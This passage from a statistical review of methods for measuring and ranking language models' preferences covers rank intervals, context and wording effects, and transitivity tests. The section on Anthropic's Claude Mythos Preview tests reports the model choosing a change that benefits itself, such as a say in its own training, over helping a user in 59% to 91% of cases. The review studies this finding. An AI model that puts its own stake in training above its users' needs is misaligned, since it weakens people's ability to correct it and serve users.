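2. For each pair, calculate the standard error of the difference, using the covariance as well as the two variances.
3. Simulate sets of errors from a normal distribution with that covariance matrix. In each set, find the largest error in any difference, measured in standard errors.
4. Take the 95th percentile of these largest errors as the critical value c.
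5. Give every difference an interval of its estimate plus or minus c standard errors.
6. For each outcome, count the outcomes that are surely above it and surely below it, meaning that the interval for the difference excludes zero. With n outcomes, the rank interval runs from 1 + (number surely above) to n − (number surely below).

The intervals in step 5 are simultaneous, meaning that in large samples there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains its true difference. When they all do, the outcomes counted as surely above or below are truly above or below, so every rank interval contains the true rank. This argument holds however close the utilities are.

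Suppose four outcomes, A, B, C and D, have estimated utilities of 1.2, 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, and the simultaneous intervals extend 0.35 on either side of each estimated difference. A is 0.3 above B, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.65, so their order is uncertain. A is 0.4 above C, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.75, so A is surely above C. B and C are only 0.1 apart, so their order is also uncertain. D is at least 1.3 below all the others, so it is surely last.

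| Outcome | Estimated utility | Surely above it | Surely below it | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | none | C, D | 1–2 |
| B | 0.9 | none | D | 1–3 |
| C | 0.8 | A | D | 2–3 |
| D | −0.5 | A, B, C | none | 4 |

Checking whether the separate utility intervals overlap is too strict a test, as it is with single pairs. If the four estimates are independent and equally precise, a margin of 0.35 on the differences implies a standard error of about 0.096 for each utility. Separate intervals that jointly hold with 95% confidence would then extend 0.24 on either side. A's interval would reach down to 0.96 and C's up to 1.04. Because these overlap, A, B and C would all get the rank interval 1–3, even though the intervals for the differences rule out C as the top outcome.

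Goldstein and Spiegelhalter dealt with this by shortening the intervals. When two estimates are equally precise, bars of 1.39 standard errors on either side don't overlap if and only if a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. These bars suit a reader with two particular institutions in mind, such as a parent choosing between two local schools, but they don't allow for the many comparisons in a whole table.

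*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) uses an older approach, deriving simultaneous rank intervals from John Tukey's 1953 test for comparing many means. If the errors are independent and normal, the probability that all the intervals are correct equals the stated confidence level when all the means are equal, and is higher otherwise. The paper's software, ICRanks, assumes independent estimates. Fitted utilities are not independent, because each comparison affects the estimates for two outcomes, so a method that accepts a full covariance matrix is more suitable.

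### One rank or the whole ranking

A marginal rank interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rank of one outcome, which the analyst must choose before seeing the results. Simultaneous rank intervals have a 95% chance of all containing the true ranks of their outcomes. The calculations differ only in step 3. For a marginal interval, the analyst takes the largest error over the n − 1 differences that involve the chosen outcome, instead of over all pairs, so the critical value is smaller.

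With four equally precise outcomes, the critical value is about 2.57 for simultaneous intervals and 2.35 for marginal intervals. Using marginal intervals in the worked example would reduce the margin from 0.35 to 0.32, which changes none of the rank intervals. With 500 outcomes, the critical values are about 5.0 and 3.6, so the choice matters more.

Suppose the true utilities of 500 outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and each difference has a standard error of 0.066, which is about what 720 answers per outcome would give under the ideal conditions described earlier. For an outcome in the middle of the ranking, the marginal interval would span about 48 places and the simultaneous interval about 66. Even under these conditions, the data wouldn't justify reporting that an outcome ranked 250th rather than 240th.

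The R package csranks calculates both kinds of interval. It takes the estimates and their covariance matrix as input, so it works for fitted utilities as well as test scores. It can also shorten the intervals by testing the differences in stages. Chetverikov and colleagues demonstrate it on 37 countries' mathematics results from the 2018 PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. As in many rankings, the extremes are much clearer than the middle. The United Kingdom's estimated rank is 13, with a marginal interval of 7 to 23. In the simultaneous analysis, Germany's interval is 7 to 24, while Colombia's 95% interval contains only last place.

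A marginal interval is appropriate for a study designed to find out where a model ranks one particular outcome. A paper that reports the whole ranking, or discusses whichever outcome came first, needs simultaneous intervals. In a long table of marginal intervals, some will exclude the true rank, and readers tend to notice the most surprising entries.

### Partial orders

The differences whose intervals exclude zero form a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs have a definite order and others don't. In the worked example, A is above C, and A, B and C are all above D. B's position relative to A and to C is undetermined. Three of the 24 possible orderings of the four outcomes are consistent with this: A-B-C-D, B-A-C-D and A-C-B-D.

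Treating open pairs as ties would misrepresent the results. The order of A and B is open, and so is the order of B and C, but A is surely above C. If outcomes were sorted into tiers of equals, B would belong in the same tier as both A and C, which can't share one. Definite orderings are transitive, so if one outcome is surely above a second and the second is surely above a third, the first is always surely above the third.

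A partial order can also contain information that the rank intervals lose. Suppose a study compares A with B many times and C with D many times, but rarely makes comparisons across the two pairs, and finds only that A is above B and C is above D. The rank intervals would be 1–3 for A and C and 2–4 for B and D. These intervals allow eight orderings, but the partial order allows only six. For example, the intervals allow B to be second and A third, even though the study found that A is above B.

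*Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) draws the partial order as a Hasse diagram. Each item is a point, with a line running down to each item immediately below it. In the worked example, lines would run from A to C, from C to D and from B to D. A diagram of 500 outcomes would be unreadable, but a study can publish the list of definite pairs as a data file and draw the diagram only for the outcomes it discusses.

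### Rankings that change with the prompt

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, by Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), is the most detailed application of these methods to language models. It ranks models by human votes and doesn't measure what the models themselves prefer. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to their prompt and pick the better one.

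The study uses a contextual Bradley–Terry model, in which the utility of each language model depends on features of the prompt:

θᵢ(x) = β₀ᵢ + xᵀβᵢ

Here x is a list of prompt features, β₀ᵢ is model i's utility when all the features are zero, and βᵢ describes how that utility changes with each feature. The probability that people prefer model j to model i is the logistic function of θⱼ(x) − θᵢ(x). Avelar Menendez and colleagues fit the coefficients by maximum likelihood, estimate their covariance with a bootstrap, and apply the counting method at each value of x to get a set of rank intervals for every kind of prompt.

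In the first analysis, the only feature is the length of the prompt in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The data set has about 55,000 votes, and the analysis covers five models from 2023. These are some of the 95% simultaneous intervals:

| Prompt length in tokens | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2.1 | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 88 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 |
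| 89 to 131 | 1 | 2 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| 240 to 351 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 1–5 |
| 470 to 974 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| 1,127 and above | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |

The rank intervals give a nearly complete order for short prompts but leave the order uncertain for long ones. The estimated utilities alone would mislead a reader, because they put Vicuna-7b, a small open model, first for all prompts longer than 455 tokens, including prompts too long for it to process. That estimate comes from extending a straight line beyond most of the data, and the rank interval of 1–5 correctly shows that it is worthless.

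In the model, the starting utilities β₀ᵢ matter less as prompts get longer, and eventually the order depends only on the slopes βᵢ. The data can't distinguish any two of the five slopes, so for very long prompts each outcome's interval includes every rank. All the intervals assume that utility changes linearly with length, and they could be misleading if it doesn't.

The second analysis uses about 140,000 votes, ten newer models and ten labels for the content of the prompt, such as code, creativity or mathematics. Many of the intervals are wide. For prompts labelled only as problem solving, eight of the ten models have intervals that include first place. Some differences are clear, however, including a reversal between Qwen-Max and Grok-4 that a single overall leaderboard would not show. For prompts that combine several labels typical of complex coding, Qwen-Max has an estimated rank of 2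 with an interval of 1–3, and Grok-4 is last with no uncertainty. For creative prompts, Grok-4 is first with no uncertainty, and Qwen-Max has an estimated rank of 9 with an interval of 4–10.

The intervals in the second analysis are marginal, which weakens some of its conclusions. The tables for single labels contain 100 intervals, so up to five could be expected to miss the true rank. Avelar Menendez and colleagues highlight Grok-4's interval of exactly 1 for prompts labelled "specificity" as clear dominance. This is one of the most striking of the 100 results, so it would need a simultaneous interval to support it.

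### From human votes to a model's own choices

The counting method works the same way when the items are outcomes and a language model does the choosing, because it needs only estimated utilities and a covariance matrix that reflects their errors. The contextual model also applies. Its features could describe the wording of the question or the deployment context, and the analyst could then see which parts of the language model's ranking hold across all the wordings and contexts.

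The covariance matrix is harder to get right. Fifty-five thousand votes come from many people with many different prompts, so extra votes cover more of the population that the ranking is about. Sampling twenty answers from one language model to one question is more like asking one person the same question twenty times than polling twenty voters.

Suppose the margin of 0.35 in the worked example reflects only the sampling of answers under a single wording. Ten times as many answers would reduce it to 0.11, and A would clearly rank first. Now suppose the differences between utilities also vary between wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correct margin for a claim about wordings in general is then 0.62 with the original answers and 0.53 with ten times as many. In both cases A, B and C all have the rank interval 1–3, which only more wordings would narrow.

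A similar problem arises whenever the analyst controls the number of comparisons. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) ranks ten methods for detecting language models' wrong answers. It simulates 100 matches between each pair of methods for every combination of model and data set, then calculates rank intervals from the results. Simulating 1,000 matches would narrow the intervals without adding evidence about the methods.

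Human votes are not perfectly independent either, though they come much closer. Avelar Menendez and colleagues split each conversation with several turns into separate comparisons, although the same person presumably judged all its turns.

The underlying theory also fits preference studies less well. Avelar Menendez and colleagues assume a small, fixed number of items and a growing number of votes, whereas a preference study may have 500 outcomes with about 36 comparisons each. *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (Fan, Lou and colleagues, 2022) allows the number of items to grow, but it assumes that pairs are selected at random and that all comparisons are independent. The adaptive selection used by Mazeika and colleagues violates the first assumption, and a model's repeated answers violate the second if the claim is meant to cover more than one wording.

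### When the intervals are wide

If an outcome could rank anywhere from 200th to 260th, a reader needs to know that before drawing conclusions from its position. Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* that intervals too wide to be useful are a common problem in rankings of universities and hospitals, but removing the intervals would not make a ranking more precise.

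Much of the width comes from answering every question about the ranking at once. A study can often get a clear answer from the same data by asking a narrower question, such as whether the model prefers A to B. If the study chooses that pair in advance, the critical value is 1.96, and the margin in the worked example falls from 0.35 to 0.27. Since A is 0.30 above B, the interval for their difference excludes zero, and the study can report that the model ranks A higher. The reduction is much larger with 500 outcomes, where establishing the order of one chosen pair takes about a sixth as many answers as establishing it within a full simultaneous ranking.

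The analyst has to choose the pair before looking at the results, because the 1.96 rule isn't valid for a pair found by searching all 124,750 for the largest gap. Wang and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, for whether one item ranks above another for every prompt in a domain. This would suit a claim that a model prefers one outcome to another regardless of how the question is phrased.

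Many claims about model values concern the top of the list, and these don't require exact ranks. In the earlier example of 500 outcomes, if the analyst chose an outcome in advance and its estimated rank was 33, its marginal interval would run from about 27 to 42. This interval doesn't establish the exact rank, but it is enough to show that the outcome is in the top 50.

To show which outcomes could be in the top k, Fan and colleagues construct a set that contains all of the true top k with a stated confidence. The csranks package does the same. In the PISA data, Chetverikov and colleagues find that 12 of the 37 countries could be among the top five in mathematics, and they exclude the other 25 with 95% confidence. The estimated top five are Japan, Korea, Estonia, the Netherlands and Poland, and the other seven candidates include Canada, Finland and Switzerland. In the worked example, the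 set for first place is A and B.

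## Distributions of preferences over prompts and contexts

If a study asks a model about the same two outcomes in several wordings or during several tasks, it gets several preference probabilities. A single average hides how much they differ. The alternative is to publish the distribution over a stated set of prompts and contexts. For each comparison that matters to its conclusions, a study would then give:

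- the preference probability in each context, with its interval
- quantiles across prompts, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, if there are enough prompts to estimate them
- the share of contexts in which the first outcome beats the second, meaning that its preference probability is above 0.5

The same format works for utility differences and ranks.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer et al., 2023) put each moral choice to models in several question formats and averaged the answers. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024) called for benchmarks to use many wordings of each instruction. PromptEval (2024) estimates the quantiles of a model's accuracy across many prompts with little compute. A developer who wants accurate answers can use the prompt that works best, so the top of an accuracy distribution is useful by itself. Preference questions have no correct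 answers, so no prompt is best in that sense, and the whole distribution matters.

### Rewordings and changes of task

A rewording keeps the meaning of the question, as when "Which do you prefer?" becomes "Which do you like better?" If the model answers the two differently, the difference is measurement error. Averaging over rewordings therefore makes sense, and using more of them makes the average more precise.

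A change of task, unlike a change of wording, may give a model good reason to choose differently between two options. For example, it may choose one when writing a news article and the other when writing a video script. An average over tasks mixes separate quantities, and its value depends on how much weight each task gets. Studies therefore need to vary task and wording separately, with several wordings for each task. The spread within each task then measures the effect of wording, and the spread between the tasks' averages measures the effect of the task.

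Some changes are hard to classify. A translation is supposed to keep the meaning, but *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found that translating 18 dilemmas into English moved eight models' choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average, with two to six choices reversing. The paper treats language as a measurement condition that should be stated with the result. Studies can likewise report any doubtful case as a separate context.

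The observed spread across prompts also includes sampling noise, so quantiles taken directly from the raw probabilities would be too far apart. With 20 answers per prompt and probabilities near 0.5, an observed standard deviation of 0.15 corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 0.10.

### A worked example

Suppose a model picks outcome A over outcome B with probability 0.9 in three contexts and 0.2 in two others. These summaries are all correct:

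| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Median context | 0.90 |
| Share of contexts in which A beats B | 3 of 5 |
| Mean with equal weights | 0.62 |
| Mean if the last two contexts make up 80% of use | 0.34 |

With equal weights, the mean is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2)/5 = 0.62, and a study would report that the model prefers A. If the last two contexts make up 80% of use, the mean is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, and the model picks B about two-thirds of the time. The model's answers are the same in both calculations. The model picks B more often overall if the last two contexts make up more than about 57% of use.

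Equal weights are also a choice, and they depend on how the researcher divides the contexts. If the last two were a forum post and a forum comment, a researcher might count them as a single context. The equal-weight mean would then rise from 0.62 to 0.725, although the model's behaviour would be unchanged.

### Who chooses the weights

The right weights for prompts and contexts depend on the question. A study of how often a model picks A in practice should weight them by how often they occur in actual use. Developers can estimate these frequencies from their logs, but outside researchers usually can't, and the frequencies differ between products and change over time. If the question is whether a model ever favours a dangerous outcome, the study should report the result from the worst context instead of the average.

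Anyone who chooses the weights after seeing the results can pick ones that give the conclusion they want. In the example, a company could defend 0.62 and a critic 0.34. Fixing the contexts and weights in advance prevents this. Publishing the value for each context is even more useful, because readers can then apply their own weights. A study can also publish the break-even weight, at which the conclusion would change, so that readers can judge the conclusion without knowing the exact pattern of use.

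### What five contexts can support

If the five contexts were a random sample, their equal-weight mean of 0.62 could also estimate the mean across contexts in general. The standard deviation of the five probabilities is 0.38, so the standard error of the mean is 0.17. With five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side, from about 0.14 to 1.10, and is cut off at 1 because a probability can't be higher. Calculating the interval on the utility scale and converting back gives about 0.16 to 0.97. Both intervals include 0.5, so the data do not show whether the model favours A across contexts in general. Narrowing the interval to 0.10 either side of the mean would take about 60 contexts with the same spread.

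Five contexts reveal even less about rare cases. If one context in ten produces unusual answers, a random sample of five has a 59% chance of containing none of them. Even if A won in all five, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of contexts where A loses would be 45%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 contexts, with A winning in every one.

These calculations are also optimistic, because researchers normally choose contexts by hand. The interval then has no clear population to refer to.

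Two contexts can be enough to disprove the claim that a model prefers A everywhere, though five can't establish it. If the model picks A in 18 of 20 answers in one context and 4 of 20 in another, the difference is 0.70, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.92. This is strong evidence that the preference reverses between those two contexts.

### The design of LLMs Contain Multitudes

The main variable in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) is the deployment context, meaning the task a model is carrying out when it makes the choice. Trhlik and colleagues note that Mazeika and colleagues had tested their utilities by translating the questions into seven languages, rephrasing them, relabelling the options and placing unrelated text before the question, none of which changes the task.

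The study uses five contexts: the bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. Every prompt except the bare question opens with a line such as "You are writing a reddit post" and closes with an instruction to reason within that task. The model can write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing option A or B. The researchers chose contexts that differ in formality, audience and point of view. They avoided telling the model to play a character because earlier work had shown that this changes its answers.

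They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two experiments:

1. In the first, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were subjective, such as having "better vibes", and two were objective, such as life expectancy. Each of the 105 pairs of countries appeared 20 times in each order, which makes 126,000 answers per model.
2. In the second, they compared 50 outcomes adapted from the list by Mazeika and colleagues. Each of the 1,225 pairs appeared ten times in each order, for 122,500 answers per model.

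The total is more than 1.2 million choices. The rankings of countries and outcomes changed between contexts, and so did the exchange rates implied by the utilities.

To compare the effect of context with that of less meaningful changes, Trhlik and colleagues reran the country experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with reworded instructions and at five other temperatures. They then tested whether the model's choices differed significantly between conditions. They call each test a cell, and there are 60 cells for context (six traits times ten pairs of contexts), 30 for wording (one for each trait and context) and 150 for temperature.

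| What changed | Significant cells | Expected by chance | Mean shift in a country's rank, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 (37%) | 3 | 1.03 (subjective traits only) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) | 7.5 | 0.20 to 0.54 |

The tests use a 5% threshold without correcting for multiple comparisons, so about one cell in 20 would be significant even if nothing had changed. The temperature result is what chance would produce. If the cells were independent, three or more of 30 would also be significant by chance about 19% of the time. The result for contexts is far above chance.

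However, the wording comparison uses only one alternative wording for each context. It shows that this particular rewording had little effect, but other rewordings could have a larger one.

### Why counts of significant cells are not effect sizes

A cell is significant when its shift is large compared with the noise, so the number of significant cells depends on the size of the shifts, how consistent the model is, and how many answers the researchers collect. With enough answers, even a shift of a tenth of a place would be significant in every cell.

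In an example from the study's appendix, removing the reasoning step made the shifts between contexts smaller for Llama-3.3-70B, even though the number of significant cells rose from 22 to 41 out of 60. One of the study's measures is the average gap in rank between richer "Global North" countries and the others. On subjective traits, this gap differed by 2.0 places between the bare question and the vlog script when the model reasoned first, and by only 1.0 when it didn't. Without reasoning, the model gave the same answer in both option orders more often (87.7% of the time, up from 81.6%), so the tests could detect smaller differences.

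Counts of significant shifts can also mislead in comparisons between models. In the outcome experiment, outcomes moved an average of 2.7 places out of 50 between contexts for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.6 places for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 12% of the shifts were significant for Llama and 33% for Claude. Trhlik and colleagues describe Claude as the most context-sensitive of the five models and Llama-3.1-8B as the least, but the average shifts don't support that order.

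The test behind the 22 cells can miss real changes too. It compares how often the first-listed country of each pair wins in the two contexts, then adds up the differences over all 105 pairs. Shifts in opposite directions partly cancel, so two contexts could produce different rankings without a significant result.

The rank shifts are a better guide, although the two main figures are not directly comparable. The mean shift of 1.03 places between contexts covers only the subjective traits, while the 0.36 places between wordings also includes the objective ones, which barely move. The study's rank correlations allow a fairer comparison. The correlation between the two wordings averages 0.98 for the subjective traits, and the correlation between contexts is 0.924, apparently for the same traits. These correspond to typical (root-mean-square) shifts of about 0.9 and 1.7 places, so by this measure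 context has about twice the effect of this one rewording, rather than the roughly threefold ratio between the main figures.

Some of the shift between wordings is noise. Running the experiment at a temperature of 0.8 instead of 1.0 moved countries by an average of 0.21 places, and a repeat at the same temperature would probably move them by nearly as much. Future studies could measure this baseline directly by running one condition twice, and report it.

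### The bare question as a context

Most preference studies use the bare question and treat the result as the model's general preference. Trhlik and colleagues argue that the bare question is itself a context. With no task specified, the models tended to reason in a formal style close to that of the school essay, and they hedged more than in any other condition. All five models leaned further towards the Global North under the bare question than on average across contexts. In the outcome experiment, rankings from the bare question differed from those in other contexts by 2.7 places on average, compared with 3.0 for rankings from the Reddit post and about 2.3 for those from each of the other three contexts.

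The general argument is convincing. A model has to interpret a question somehow, and leaving out the task doesn't make its interpretation neutral. The evidence that the bare question is an outlier is weaker, because it depends on which four contexts it is compared with. A set with more formal tasks might have put it near the middle. The bare question is also a realistic context, since people ask chatbots questions without explaining why.

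The study proposes that researchers publish any claim about a model's preferences together with the framings that produced it, and either limit their conclusions to those framings or measure how the result varies across them. This minimum standard would take almost no effort to adopt. It does not require weights, quantiles or a random sample of contexts, so a study could meet it and still publish an average that few users would ever encounter.

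### Fifty ways to ask the same question

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested many more wordings. They started with the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a language model write paraphrases, ten at a time, until they had a set of 50. They used these prompts to have five models choose between baby names, between numbers and between the names of fictional cities. For each kind of item, each model compared 200 pairs in both orders under every prompt, making 20,000 choices.

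The researchers looked for features that make an item more likely to win. Larger numbers won 70% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. Most of the models also tended to favour names with soft "bouba" sounds over names with sharp "kiki" sounds, which is the finding the title refers to. For each feature, they plot the distribution of its win rate over the 50 prompts, which is the kind of reporting proposed here. Each win rate comes from up to 400 choices, so sampling alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.025. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 21 distributions in the main figure were significantly wider than chance would produce.

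Prompts made a clearly significant difference in nine of the 14 combinations of model and item type tested in the appendix. The evidence was weaker in three, and the other two, Gemini 3 Flash with numbers and with names, showed no significant effect. The estimated variance in win rate between prompts ranges from 0.001 to 0.011, which is a standard deviation of about 0.03 to 0.10. At the upper end, two ordinary prompts could easily give win rates of 0.45 and 0.60.

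Not all of the 50 prompts are paraphrases of each other. One is "Regarding these two names, which one would you put first?", and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually responded with the name that comes first alphabetically. Others ask which name has "greater intrinsic value" or which the model would "champion". These could be different questions, so the spread over the 50 prompts overstates the effect of rewording alone. Researchers who generate paraphrases automatically could have people check whether the prompts mean the same thing before any model answers them.

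The prompt about putting an item first also shows that consistent answers are not necessarily a good measure of preference. Blumer and colleagues calculated how many of a model's choices conflict with the single ordering that fits them best. When the items were numbers, 0.2% of choices conflicted under that prompt, compared with a third when the question was which number the model would "personally fancy". The more consistent answers probably reflect numerical order rather than a preference.

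The results from this study and from *LLMs Contain Multitudes* are easier to reconcile if weak preferences are more sensitive to wording. Suppose a rewording adds 0.3 to the utility difference between two options, on a scale where that difference has a variance of one. If the model was indifferent, its probability of preferring the favoured option rises from 50% to 62%. If it already preferred that option 97.7% of the time, the probability rises only to 98.9%. Models probably have few strong preferences between baby names, so the same rewording has a more visible effect on those choices.

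### Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers have begun to run similar tests. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety and welfare evaluations, includes two of them.

The first test measured which of 3,600 tasks the model prefers to do. Of these, 3,170 came from categories of real use, which at least partly ties the results to a known population. The standard prompt presented two tasks and told the model that the choice was entirely up to it. Anthropic also tried a casual paraphrase, a version in which other agents would do the leftover tasks, and versions asking which task was most enjoyable, engaging or helpful. The scores from these framings correlated at 0.73 to 0.89, except for the "most helpful" version, which correlated at only 0.48 with the model's preferences.

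Anthropic concludes that the preferences are relatively robust to rewording. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.73 means that two random tasks come in the same order under both framings about 76% of the time. The figure is 85% for a correlation of 0.89 and 66% for 0.48. The preferences are not arbitrary, but many individual comparisons change. Some of this change is noise, and correlating two runs of the standard prompt would have shown how much. Asking which task is most helpful is a different question, so the low correlation for helpfulness is not evidence of instability.

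In the second test, the model chose between a change that would benefit it, such as having a say in its own training, and giving a user minor help. With a plain question, it chose the change 59% of the time. The rate was higher when the prompt attributed the question to Anthropic's model welfare team, and also when the prompt included a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The card gives 83% and 91% for these two framings but is inconsistent about which rate belongs to which.

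Anthropic also measured the effect of rewording. It asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, and the model's answer differed from its most common answer only 8% of the time. The preference was stable within a framing but moved by as much as 32 percentage points between framings. If the card had published only the 8% figure, the preference would have looked more stable than it was.

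### Comparisons between models

The order of the models was more stable than their rates. In Anthropic's second test, Claude Mythos Preview chose the welfare changes most often under every framing, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* reports a similar pattern, in which changing the language shifted two Claude models' individual results but not their order.

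Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, also found that results depended more on which model answered than on the wording of the prompt or the order of the options. They collected choices about air travel, restaurants and consumer products from nine open-weight models, which often disagreed even about the most likely choice. Researchers with a limited budget who want to make claims about language models in general may therefore learn more from adding a second model than from adding a tenth paraphrase.

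The order of models is not always stable, though. In a further experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write texts on 100 topics in the five contexts, then scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. No ranking of the models stayed the same in every context. The models' scores were very close, so small shifts changed their order.

### Whether dependence on context is a fault

One reply to these findings is that a model should respond to its context. People make different choices when they write a school essay and a video script about the same subject, and nobody concludes from this that they lack stable values. Similarly, a model that writes a Reddit post may be choosing what such a post would typically say rather than what it would itself favour.

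Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user expects, but they argue that their conclusions hold in either case. They are right about the claim that a ranking from one context may not apply in another, which matters to anyone who uses the ranking to predict behaviour. Their data would not be enough to show that a model has no stable preferences, because a model with stable preferences could produce the same data if its view of what the user expects changed between contexts.

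Appropriate adaptation also can't explain every shift. The country with the higher life expectancy is the same in a news article and a vlog, but for that trait 16 of the 50 cells across the five models showed significant shifts, compared with the two or three expected by chance. These shifts were generally small, but they suggest that context affects the models' accuracy as well as their style.

A study could test the explanation directly by asking the model, in each context, which option it prefers and which a typical author of that kind of text would choose. If only the second answer changed with the context, the model would be adapting its writing but not its stated preference. If both changed together, the results would fit both explanations, and the study would have to report a separate preference for each context.

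## Testing whether one ranking fits the answers

A confidence interval for a fitted utility is calculated on the assumption that a single set of utilities explains the choices, so it can't be used to test that assumption. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. No ranking describes these answers. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three outcomes the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. With 2,000 answers per pair, a bootstrap over answers would put each predicted probability between about 48% and 52%, so the intervals are narrow even though every prediction is wrong.

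Checking the assumption takes a separate test. Makur and Singh note that most research on these models estimates the utilities and their uncertainty, and little tests whether the models fit. Their test measures the distance between the observed preference probabilities and the closest set a chosen model could produce. When a study compares every pair, quadrupling either the number of items or the number of answers per pair halves the smallest misfit the test can reliably detect.

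### Three levels of transitivity

Other tests look at three items at a time. Suppose a model picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, defines three standards for how often it should pick x over z:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires at least 50%.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least 70%, the smaller of the two other probabilities.
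- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%, the larger of the two.

The familiar weak standard holds exactly when the relation "chosen at least half the time" is transitive, so a cycle violates it (*Is Complexity the Problem?*, 2026).

The Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstonian model with equal variances both imply strong transitivity, because their preference probability depends only on the gap between two utilities and rises with it. The gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps, so the probability of choosing x over z must be at least as high as either of the other two probabilities. In the example, the Bradley–Terry model predicts 90%. A true probability of 75% would therefore rule out every model of this type, whatever curve it uses to turn gaps into probabilities.

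### How Chawla and colleagues tested for a single ordering

Chawla and colleagues applied this idea to seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's answers to them. The four prompts were two wordings, each with and without an assigned role, such as a professional comedian. Each pair appeared in both orders, with randomly chosen letters as labels.

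The test has four steps:

1. Sort the items by their average share of wins against the other 49.
2. For each of the 19,600 sets of three items, calculate how far the probability of picking the highest item over the lowest falls short of the strong standard, counting zero if it doesn't. The average is the deficit.
3. Fit a curve that predicts each preference probability from the gap in average wins and never decreases as the gap grows.
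4. Simulate 1,000 data sets from the curve and count how many have a deficit at least as large as the observed one.

The simulation is necessary because sampling noise alone creates deficits. If all three true probabilities are 0.7, the observed share for x over z will be below the larger of the other two observed shares about two-thirds of the time.

The observed deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. For example, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but usually sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete.

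Mixing answers from different prompts could produce such results, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. All the tests were still significant at the 5% level, and most had a p-value of 0.001. The size of the violations varied much more. The median excess over the simulated deficit was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, so the probability of picking the highest item over the lowest fell short by about 9 percentage points more than noise would explain. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was 0.0002, so one ordering would describe those answers almost perfectly even though the result is significant.

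### Which explanations the test rules out

Chawla and colleagues' test assumes that every item has the same kind of noise, so they go too far in concluding that no single utility, "however noisy", can explain the violations.

Suppose a Thurstonian model gives x, y and z mean utilities of 1.0, 0 and −0.2, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The model picks x over y 92% of the time and y over z 53% of the time, but it picks x over z only 65% of the time, because z's utility varies so much. That is 27 percentage points below the 92% that the strong standard requires, even though all the answers come from a single ordering of the mean utilities.

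He and Natenzon (2023) show that models in which noise differs between pairs in this way imply only moderate transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues use such a model, fitting a separate variance for each outcome. Chawla and colleagues include it among the models they reject, but their test doesn't apply to it. Their second statistic is based on a rule that the Bradley–Terry model imposes on the odds among three items, but unequal noise can break that rule too. A test of moderate or weak transitivity would be more informative, because independent noise of unequal size can't violate either.

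The test also uses average wins as an approximation for utilities. This works well when the utilities lie close together, but is less accurate when a model's choice probabilities are near 0 or 1. Researchers can check whether this affects the test by simulating answers from a fitted Bradley–Terry model and running the test on them. If the test rejects much more than 5% of the simulated data sets at the 5% level, its p-values are too small.

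### A mixture of orderings

For each answer, the mixture model that Chawla and colleagues propose first picks one of several orderings, with probability πₖ for ordering k. Then, with probability αₖ, it chooses between the two items at random, which allows for the times when a language model says it is picking arbitrarily. Otherwise it follows a Bradley–Terry model with that ordering's scores:

P(x ≻ y) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(sₖ(x) − sₖ(y))) ]

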